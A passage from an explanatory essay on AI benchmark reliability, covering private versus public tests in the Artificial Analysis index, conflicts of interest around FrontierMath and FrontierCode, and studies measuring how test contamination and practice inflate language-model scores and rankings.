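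Moonshot had answered its critics more quickly in July. *被马斯克视为“竞争对手”，月之暗面公开回应外界质疑* (吕, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai, reported that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Kimi's enterprise business, responded to doubts about K3 within days of its release. Huang said the model's progress came from original changes to its architecture and denied that Moonshot had copied existing models through distillation.

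Moonshot has a financial stake in its reputation. *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026) cited reports in July that the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion in its last funding round before the listing. Moonshot did not comment on those reports. Its largest source of revenue was selling access to its models through an API, which lets customers' software use them, and a high ranking helps attract API customers.

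Pearl and 杨 quoted nobody from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Hugging Face. Google advertised its first place on version 5 within a day. Cognition took part in the launch, releasing FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day. According to 杨, when Cognition introduced the first FrontierCode in June, it stressed that a project's maintainers care about the style of a change, its scope and the risk of breaking something else. Cognition makes coding tools, so it benefits when a prominent index adopts its idea of good code.

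### Looking at usage and time instead

Some people tried to judge open models without the index. Dax Raad, co-founder of the software company OpenCode, looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies. Raad estimated that one rack of powerful Nvidia servers, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled almost all of the DeepSeek traffic there on 27 October. VnExpress presented this as surprisingly little traffic for models that receive so much attention.

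In July, however, Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios. Both findings can be true if OpenRouter is a small part of the market, as some experts cautioned in Business Insider. Other services handle more tokens. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

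None of these figures can show whether the old scores were inflated. A customer may knowingly choose a weaker model because it is cheap, and a good model may get little traffic because few companies trust its maker.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had achieved earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A three-month lag sounds much less dramatic than a fall from fourth place to ninth. A lag in days is easier to interpret than a gap in points, whose meaning changes whenever the index does, but it still depends on the tests that produced the scores.

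### Three claims that people ran together

Ramaswamy's question and 杨's article each combine three independent claims: that preparing for public tests had inflated scores, that open-weight developers had inflated theirs more than others, and that private tests are the remedy.

Inflated scores change the gap between proprietary and open models only if one group's scores are inflated more than the other's. Suppose a proprietary model would score 50 without preparation and an open one would score 44. If preparation adds 8 points to each, they score 58 and 52, and the gap is 6 points with or without a perfectly secret test. But if preparation adds 8 points to the proprietary model and 11 to the open one, they score 58 and 55, and a secret test would widen the gap from 3 points to 6. A wider gap is therefore evidence that the open models' scores were inflated more, but only if the old and new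 tests measure the same abilities.

The table compares what each party said about the three claims.

| Who | Were scores inflated? | Did open-weight developers inflate more? | Are private tests the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Said labs could game tests, but gave no estimate | Made no such claim | Yes, in part |
| Ramaswamy | Suggested it | Suggested it | Implied it |
| Lambert | Said open models had been overrated | Did not accuse them of it | Called good tests hard to make |
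| Hsu | Offered another explanation | Offered another explanation | Did not address it |
| 杨 | Yes | Implied it | Yes |

Even if open-weight developers did inflate their scores more, the claim that private tests are the remedy needs separate evidence, because new public tests might have removed much of the same advantage.

A tester could check whether scores were inflated by giving the same model published and unpublished questions of equal difficulty and measuring how far its score drops on the unpublished ones. Comparing that drop in open-weight and proprietary models would show whether one group's scores were more inflated. The change from version 4.3 to version 5 was a poor substitute for this experiment because Artificial Analysis changed the tests' subjects, difficulty and weights while making more of them private.

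## The objection that outsiders cannot check a secret test

Anyone who doubts a model's score on HLE-Diamond can download the 1,000 questions, run the model and compare its answers with the key, but nobody outside Artificial Analysis can do that for AA-Briefcase. For most of the weight in version 5, readers have to trust that the answer keys are right, that the tasks resemble the work they are meant to represent and that the tester ran the models properly. The objection to private tests is that mistakes outsiders can't see or correct may reduce accuracy more than secrecy improves it.

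### What outsiders find in public tests

Humanity's Last Exam, the public test behind HLE-Diamond, has 2,500 questions. Researchers later reviewed all of them and could confirm only 668 as written. They repaired another 1,143 and listed the remaining 689 as uncertain. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors.

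Errors in the answer key lower good models' scores most, because they cause right answers to be marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for a random fifth of the questions. A model that can solve 60% of the questions will score about 48%, and one that can solve 50% will score about 40%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. Real errors are probably not random, and they could distort a ranking more than this if they cluster in the hardest questions, where the best models differ.

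The index has already benefited from public scrutiny. According to Artificial Analysis, HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, made with input from research communities. Outside researchers can't help correct AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode in the same way, because those tests are private.

Graders make mistakes too. One team revised Omni-MATH, a public collection of competition problems, and had two AI judges mark the same answers from five models. The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking. People examined a sample of the disagreements and found that the benchmark's original judge was wrong in 96.4% of them.

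Four of the nine evaluations in version 5, with 45% of the total weight, use an OpenAI model as their only AI judge. GPT-5.6 Luna marks HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and AA-Omniscience, and GPT-6 Luna judges FrontierCode alongside automatic tests. Anyone can regrade HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf with a different judge, but only the companies that hold the questions can regrade AA-Omniscience and FrontierCode, which make up 30% of the index.

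Whether a test is fair can also be a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave flawed tests as one reason for abandoning a public coding benchmark that OpenAI had released in 2024. Some of the tests accepted only one way of writing a correct solution, and others checked for things that weren't in the task description.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes "thoroughness" criteria, which deliberately penalise models for missing unstated requirements that a good programmer should infer from the instructions and the existing code. If a prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both. This is sensible, but it is hard to distinguish a requirement that a model should have inferred from one that nobody could have guessed. Failing a single blocking criterion means a score of zero, and programmers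 would surely argue about some of the 132 tasks if they could read them.

AA-Briefcase raises a similar doubt about coverage. Its 91 tasks make up 15% of the index but come from only four business scenarios. Readers can judge only from the public sample whether the tasks resemble an accountant's or a lawyer's work.

### Owners can find errors themselves

The owner of a secret test can still check it. Cognition used people and AI to audit its prompts, reference solutions and grading criteria, and as a result its reference solution differs from the project's own in 80% of tasks. In one case an AI auditor found a security hole in the original code, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, and the physicists behind CritPt corrected errors, typos and underspecified problems in their test.

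The most thorough correction of an unpublished test came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Its FrontierMath benchmark originally had 350 hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

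Other mathematicians had reviewed the problems blind before Epoch used them. A second review of 35 problems had found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to systems-analysis.ru. So expert review within a closed group had missed many errors, and the faulty problems stayed in use for about a year and a half. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the order of the models broadly similar. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use an index to tell strong models from weak ones, but less so when one point separates first place from second.

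### The government test that nobody could repeat

The closest precedent for the dispute over version 5 came in the spring of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Critics objected that nobody could verify CAISI's conclusion because it was based partly on private tests.

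CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and considered two of them free of contamination. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test models on rewriting command-line tools in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation.

CAISI combined the results by adapting item response theory, a method from exam research. It treats the models as students and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a question with difficulty δ. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

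| Benchmark | Domain | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | No | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 74% | 5 |
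| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The critics had a point, because someone who reran only the last six tests would find DeepSeek level with GPT-5.5 or at most 7 points behind it. The large gaps are on the two held-out tests and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges for which CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score from part of the tasks. CAISI weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. With that weighting, the two held-out tests make up 30% of the total across these nine tests, and all three tests with large gaps make up 50%.

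CAISI could still be right. Both models came close to full marks in mathematics, so those tests could hardly have shown a gap. CAISI also took precautions that a critic can appreciate without seeing the questions. It fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

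Still, evaluators can't compare results on a private test as they can on a public one. CAISI says in a footnote that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, tools and budgets. It could notice this only because others run the same test. If its setup for PortBench, which is private, put some models at an unusual disadvantage, no other results would reveal it. CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help people judge the design but not reproduce the score.

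The private share of version 5 is twice as large as CAISI's, and some of the organisations that hold version 5's questions have commercial interests.

### The sponsor that could see the answers

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is the best-known conflict of interest around a private benchmark. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, and in December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had set a record on it. In January 2025 it came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it.

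According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and it said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development.

That may well be true, but the holdout set that could have tested it was not ready when OpenAI announced the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

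Epoch first changed its disclosure, promising to tell people who contribute problems more clearly at the outset who pays, who sees the data and what it is for. FrontierMath's web page now states that OpenAI supports the project. The holdout set, made up of problems kept from OpenAI, was a better safeguard in principle, but it helps outsiders only if they can see the results. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a participant remarked that scores on these problems did not seem to be public.

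FrontierMath was secret from almost everyone, but not from the developer whose record score made the news. Any description of version 5's tests as private therefore needs to specify who cannot see them.

### Who holds the questions in version 5

Cognition holds FrontierCode's tasks and also competes on the test. It sells a coding agent called Devin and trains models for programming. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with SWE-2's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score at a 64% lower cost.

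The results of FrontierCode 2.0 suggest that Cognition didn't design it to flatter SWE-2. SWE-2 fell by 26 points on the new version, to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell by only 9. Grok 4.7, which had scored below SWE-2 on the old version, overtook it.

Four weeks later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported that SWE-2's successor scored 41.3% on FrontierCode, 6 points behind Opus 5.5 (47.3%) and 21 ahead of Kimi K3.1 (19.9%). Cognition had trained both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 from an earlier Kimi model, K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which is public, however, SWE-2.1 was 10 points behind Kimi K3.1 and 16 behind Opus. It also trailed Opus by 18 and 21 points on two other coding tests.

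One innocent explanation is that Cognition has firm views about what good code looks like, and those views presumably shape both its test and its models. SWE-2.1 also improved on its predecessor by more on Terminal-Bench (26 points) than on FrontierCode (17), which would be surprising if Cognition had simply trained on its secret tasks. But engineers who can read the tasks may learn from them what to work on without training on them, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

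They can compare two sets of results, though, because Artificial Analysis also runs FrontierCode, in its own harness.

| Model | Cognition's run | Artificial Analysis's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 25.7% |

The close agreement is good evidence that Cognition reports its rivals' scores fairly. The scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash differ (19.3% and 28%), but the two companies may have tested different releases. The agreement is not evidence that the tasks are sound, because both companies use the same tasks and grading criteria, and a bad criterion would lower a model's score in both columns.

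Artificial Analysis has no model of its own to promote, but it sells services to AI labs, among others, and has other ties to the industry. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate cybersecurity index with four partner companies. Vercel and Collinear AI supplied private tests, while IBM and Nvidia advised on the index's scope and methods. Artificial Analysis also ranks Nvidia's language models, and in October it described one of them as the leading American open-weight model.

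There is no sign that any of this has affected a score. A tester that favoured one customer would risk losing the others, along with the trust that makes its rankings useful. But suspicious readers cannot check a private test as they could a public one, so they have to rely on the company's reputation.

### Delangue's complaint

In June 2026, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face complained that rankings like this one favour closed services. The tester knows what it is running with an open-weight model, but a closed service may do other work around the model that the tester can't see, and any resulting improvement in the score is credited to the model.

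The reply is that the index measures services as they are sold. Someone who pays for access to Claude or GPT gets whatever system the company runs, so buyers need a score for the whole service. This is a good answer for buyers but a weaker one for anyone who wants to know how far open research has come.

Artificial Analysis doesn't fully follow the principle. For GDP.pdf, it doesn't use the document-reading features that some providers offer, because it considers them a layer above the model that would prevent a like-for-like comparison. Instead, it extracts the text itself and gives every model the same version. Another rule slightly disadvantages closed services. If a provider's filters block a question everywhere the model is available, the model may lose the points, although Artificial Analysis calls the effect immaterial.

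Delangue's complaint is stronger when applied to checking results. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat a public test on it years later. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, and if the test was also secret, outsiders then have neither the model nor the test they would need to repeat the experiment.

### What the existing safeguards cover

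Because Artificial Analysis publishes its methods and prompts, critics can object to the design of its private tests. They can point out, for example, that all six models that judge AA-Briefcase come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models compete in the ranking. The company uses two panels of three judges to reduce favouritism, but a single judge from the panel decides each verdict, and neither panel includes an open-weight model. However, critics can't tell from the published methods whether a particular requirement on a particular task is wrong.

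Sample sets let outsiders check more. With AA-Briefcase-Lite and the open-source harness, they can run whole tasks, read the work and see whether the judges' verdicts make sense. They can also compare a model's public and private scores on AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis calibrated the public part to give about the same results as the private part. If the public part has 600 questions, as the first public set did, a model with 50% accuracy should score within about 4 percentage points of its private result 95 times in 100. A larger difference would suggest a problem with one of the sets or with how someone ran it.

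That check would miss an error of 2 or 3 points, which is enough to reorder the top of the ranking. And scores on the sample and the private questions would agree partly because the company adjusted the sample until they matched. Volunteers could also look for wrong answers in the sample, but they would learn about the private questions only if Artificial Analysis had checked both sets with the same care.

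CritPt's external grading server protects against a different risk, that the company publishing the ranking could adjust the marks. It can't, because the physicists do the marking. Outsiders can complain about a badly worded problem, but they can't check the answer keys. In November the physicists made the grading more robust and Artificial Analysis regraded every model, which fixed a weakness that outsiders would have struggled to diagnose.

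### Audits, retired questions and tests without an answer key

An independent auditor could check much of what remains. A university or standards body would sign a confidentiality agreement, draw tasks at random, look for errors and rerun a few models. The sample could be small. If an auditor examined 30 of FrontierCode's 132 tasks and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 12 of the 132 were faulty. The work would be slow, since each task took more than 40 hours to write, and each additional reader would slightly raise the risk of a leak. Someone other than Cognition should choose the auditor.

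Releasing old questions does less harm to the test. When Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, it dropped at least 2,400 that it had never published. It could post these with their answers and the models' responses, so that anyone could count the mistakes in the answer key. They would not be a fair sample, because the company dropped many of them for being too easy, and a question that nearly every model gets right probably has a correct key. Retiring and publishing a random batch on a fixed schedule would be better.

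The company could strengthen this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the questions, on the day it starts using them. Once the questions are released, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed them since. This would also work for AA-Briefcase, although people couldn't check the scores until they were out of date.

Epoch AI has tried a test with no answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The problems are public, but the solutions could not have leaked because none were known. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two of the 68. The approach suits mathematics because a computer can check a proof that no person has seen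 before. Office projects cannot be checked this way, so a test like AA-Briefcase will still need judges and a secret list of requirements.

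## Whether access to public questions raises scores

Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find, so secrecy is worthwhile only if developers gain a good deal from seeing the questions. The direct way to find out would be to search each model's training data for the questions, but outsiders have no access to the data. Most developers also publish no figures on how much it overlaps with the tests, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) complained in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Researchers therefore have to infer the effect from scores.

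### Comparing old questions with new ones

Researchers usually write new questions that match a public test and measure how far a model's score drops on them. Because the new questions may be harder, they also need a comparison group that has seen neither set, such as people or models older than the public test. They estimate the inflation in the model's score by subtracting the comparison group's drop from the model's drop.

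Suppose a model scores 80% on the public questions and 70% on the new ones. If people who have seen neither set score 75% and 69%, the new questions' greater difficulty explains 6 points of the model's 10-point drop, and something particular to the public set explains the other 4. If those people score 75% and 65%, difficulty explains the whole drop, though someone who saw only the model's scores might have suspected cheating.

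Detecting a 4-point effect also requires large sets. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the model's two scores is about 8 points with 200 questions in each set, but about 3.4 points with 1,200.

A tester could avoid the difficulty problem by randomly splitting one pool of questions and publishing only part of it. The public and private parts of AA-Omniscience are close to such a split. If access helps, models trained after the public questions came out should score higher on them than on the private ones.

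Both designs can miss the effect of training on similar questions. A developer who trains a model on thousands of them may raise its score equally on both sets, which leaves no drop to measure.

### Grade-school arithmetic

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8k examples and had to write problems that took a given number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed checks that included a second person solving each one without seeing the intended solution. The team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8k's and called the set GSM1k, but did not publish it.

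GSM1k and GSM8k were closely matched in difficulty. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8k problems were right 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had little or no drop.

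That is weaker evidence for the leading models than it looks, because the best of them already scored above 95% on GSM8k, which left little room for inflation. By the formula given earlier for memorised answers, a model that would solve 95% of the problems unaided gains only 2.5 points from memorising half of the answers. On a test where it would solve 40% unaided, it would gain 30 points. GSM1k therefore provides little evidence of how far memorising could inflate the leading models' scores on hard tests.

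Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization by measuring how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k problems, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have seen. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral trained for mathematics had one of the most inflated scores, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. The team suggested that some developers had collected similar problems for training, or had chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8k score.

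Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a large drop did not mean that a model could only repeat memorized answers.

### Competition mathematics

The organisers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) set 30 new questions every year, so nobody has to write imitations of the old ones. A model that finished training at the end of 2024 could have seen that year's questions but not those of 2025, which came out in February. In scores from Artificial Analysis's harness, almost all of 19 models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people did about 4% better. The 12 Western models lost an average of 10% of their 2024 score, and the seven Chinese models lost 21%.

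Some models with similar scores on the 2024 exam had very different scores on the 2025 exam. DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3% and 88.7% on the 2024 exam, but R1 scored 13 points lower on the 2025 exam and Gemini scored one point lower.

Still, the sample is very small. The difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.09, which means that chance would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually require less than 5%. The Western average also depends heavily on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which fell from 15% to 6%. That is a drop of about three questions, but it counts as a 60% loss. Without GPT-4o, the Western average loss would be 6%. If losses are measured in percentage points instead, they average 13.7 for the Chinese models and 4.5 for the Western ones, and a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

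Both p-values assume the models are independent, but they are not. Three of the seven Chinese entries are from DeepSeek, and two others appear to be the same model, Kimi K2, with 2025 scores of 57.0% and 49.5%. If so, a change in test conditions moved one model's score by more than 7 points. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2% of its score, about as little as OpenAI's o3.

Results from other testers are weaker evidence of a difference between Chinese and Western models. In GAIR's figures, the Chinese models lost 19.4% and the Western ones 15.6%. In Vals's, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%. Both samples include many weak models, which may make the results noisier.

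Even a real difference could have a cause other than contamination. The 2025 exam may have had more questions on some topic that Chinese models handle badly, and with 30 questions in total, a few would be enough to produce the difference. Several of the models also came out after February 2025, so their developers could have trained on both exams, in which case a small drop might mean more exposure. All the Chinese models in the sample had open weights and all the Western ones were proprietary, so the comparison can't show whether a difference comes from the models' origin or from whether their weights are open.

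### Coding

The evidence on coding is newer and concerns harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in a popular open-source project. The original fixes are also public. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, and its reasons included contamination and flawed tests, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduced a different set of coding tasks.

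In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of a problem report, without access to any files, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% for projects in SWE-bench and 53% for other projects. Memory probably explains part of the gap, since the models could not look at the code. But they may remember the projects rather than the benchmark, because developers train on popular code whether or not it is used in a test.

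The best design is from *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, in which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the SWE-bench tasks but disguised the code. Their software reworded the problem report, renamed files, classes and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example), changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. They then ran the projects' own tests to confirm that reordering and rewriting had neither fixed the bug nor broken anything else. Because the underlying task stayed the same, they did not have to match two sets of questions for difficulty.

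| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop (points) | Drop as a share of disguised tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 25% |

Gemini's result is not comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. The last column shows the share of tasks a model would need to have memorized to produce the drop, calculated with the same formula as before. This accounts for strong models having less to gain from memorization.

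That share is plausible. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues revealed each problem report to the models piece by piece, without any code, and had experts judge whether the models produced details not yet revealed. Each model did so for more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

Most of the drop came from renaming, which alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on all 500 tasks by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the problem report lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and did not lower the other two models' scores. The models apparently relied more on familiarity with the code than on remembering the question. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, a model reached the same fix in 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones.

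The disguise might also lower scores by making the code harder to understand, even for a programmer who had never seen the project, because it replaces descriptive names like QuerySet with ones that don't describe the code, like LedgerSuite. To check this, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from one model and few solved tasks. If the disguise reduced the number of solved tasks by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that chance could easily hide.

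The same figures show that simply comparing scores on old and new tasks can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.27% on the new ones, a gap of almost 30 points. The disguise accounts for at most 11 of those points. The rest is probably because the new tasks were harder, although memorization may still have raised scores on the disguised tasks.

Some evidence points to a smaller effect. *SWE Atlas* compared models' successful solutions with the original code, on a scale where 1 means identical. On one measure of overlap, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08, far too little for word-for-word copying. A model could still remember where a fault is and write its own repair, which is the kind of memory the disguise seems to remove. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites several earlier papers that considered the effect of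 contamination limited. One, the original SWE-bench paper, found that older problems were no easier than newer ones. That check works when a model has seen only the older problems, but later models may have seen them all.

Besides published fixes, answers can leak through the question itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review in which about a third of successful solutions had benefited from a fix already in the problem report or its comments. Every model receives that help, and would also receive it on a private test with the same flaw.

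### Practice without the questions

Most of these studies look for a difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has studied what they leave out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the additional training that turns them into assistants. They fitted each model's accuracy *A* to the equation

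*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead for the same computing power. It was 7 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

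They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k, and tested it again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Most likely, the newer models had already trained on similar material. From late 2023, developers began to report mixing questions and instructions into their main training data, or choosing that data based on how it affected benchmark scores.

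The team also separated the effects of practice and memory. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the team scored each model on the answer it gave the highest probability. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the lead came from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

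The 19-point lead on GSM8k is more than twice the largest drop that Zhang and colleagues found with new questions. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that practice can matter more than having seen the questions. Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on the skill, since solving arithmetic problems is of at least some use outside exams and answering multiple-choice questions is of little.

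Developers can also use a public test to choose training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default trains on the highest-scoring tenth of the text. The developer needs access to the questions to do this, but doesn't have to train the model on them.

Practice material now exists for agents too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work in a terminal. The developers compared these tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench and tasks from AutomationBench, to look for copies and close paraphrases. This check addresses contamination but not practice, which the tasks are meant to provide.

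### Whether rankings survive

If access to public questions inflated every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes benchmarks whose rankings can be trusted from those whose score levels can be trusted.

In the disguise experiment, models changed rank only when their scores were close. DeepSeek stayed far ahead, but GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points above GPT 5.1 to 0.6 points below it.

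Giving every model equal practice changed the rankings more. Among the 56 base models, the average model moved 7.7 places on GSM8k and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and Pythia, an open research family, but after equal practice all three performed about as well as the computing power used to train them predicted. Qwen's developers had disclosed that they included instruction data in the main training.

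*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. If practice distorts rankings, benchmarks should agree more once every model has had the same preparation. After that preparation, two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76% (Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76).

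But the correction depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources and found that its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs almost no outside material. The model first practises on a single example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, where it earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often to that question.

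They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and to versions of it that various teams had trained to reason. In their developers' own reports, those versions had led the original by 27 points on average, but here the lead almost vanished. One exception, a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its stronger R1 model, stayed ahead, so its extra training seems to have taught it something beyond familiarity with the test.

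Artificial Analysis could not easily adopt either method, because outsiders generally can't retrain a proprietary model as they can an open-weight one.

In a Quanta Magazine profile and interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (16 October 2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta describes Hardt as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and as having studied why they drove progress anyway. Hardt is wary of rankings as well as scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that testers no longer know or control what a model saw in training, and that exposure to similar data threatens the validity of rankings. Taken with the two studies, this suggests that rankings are fairly trustworthy when models have had equal preparation,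 and much less so when their preparation is unknown.

### How much inflation, and whose

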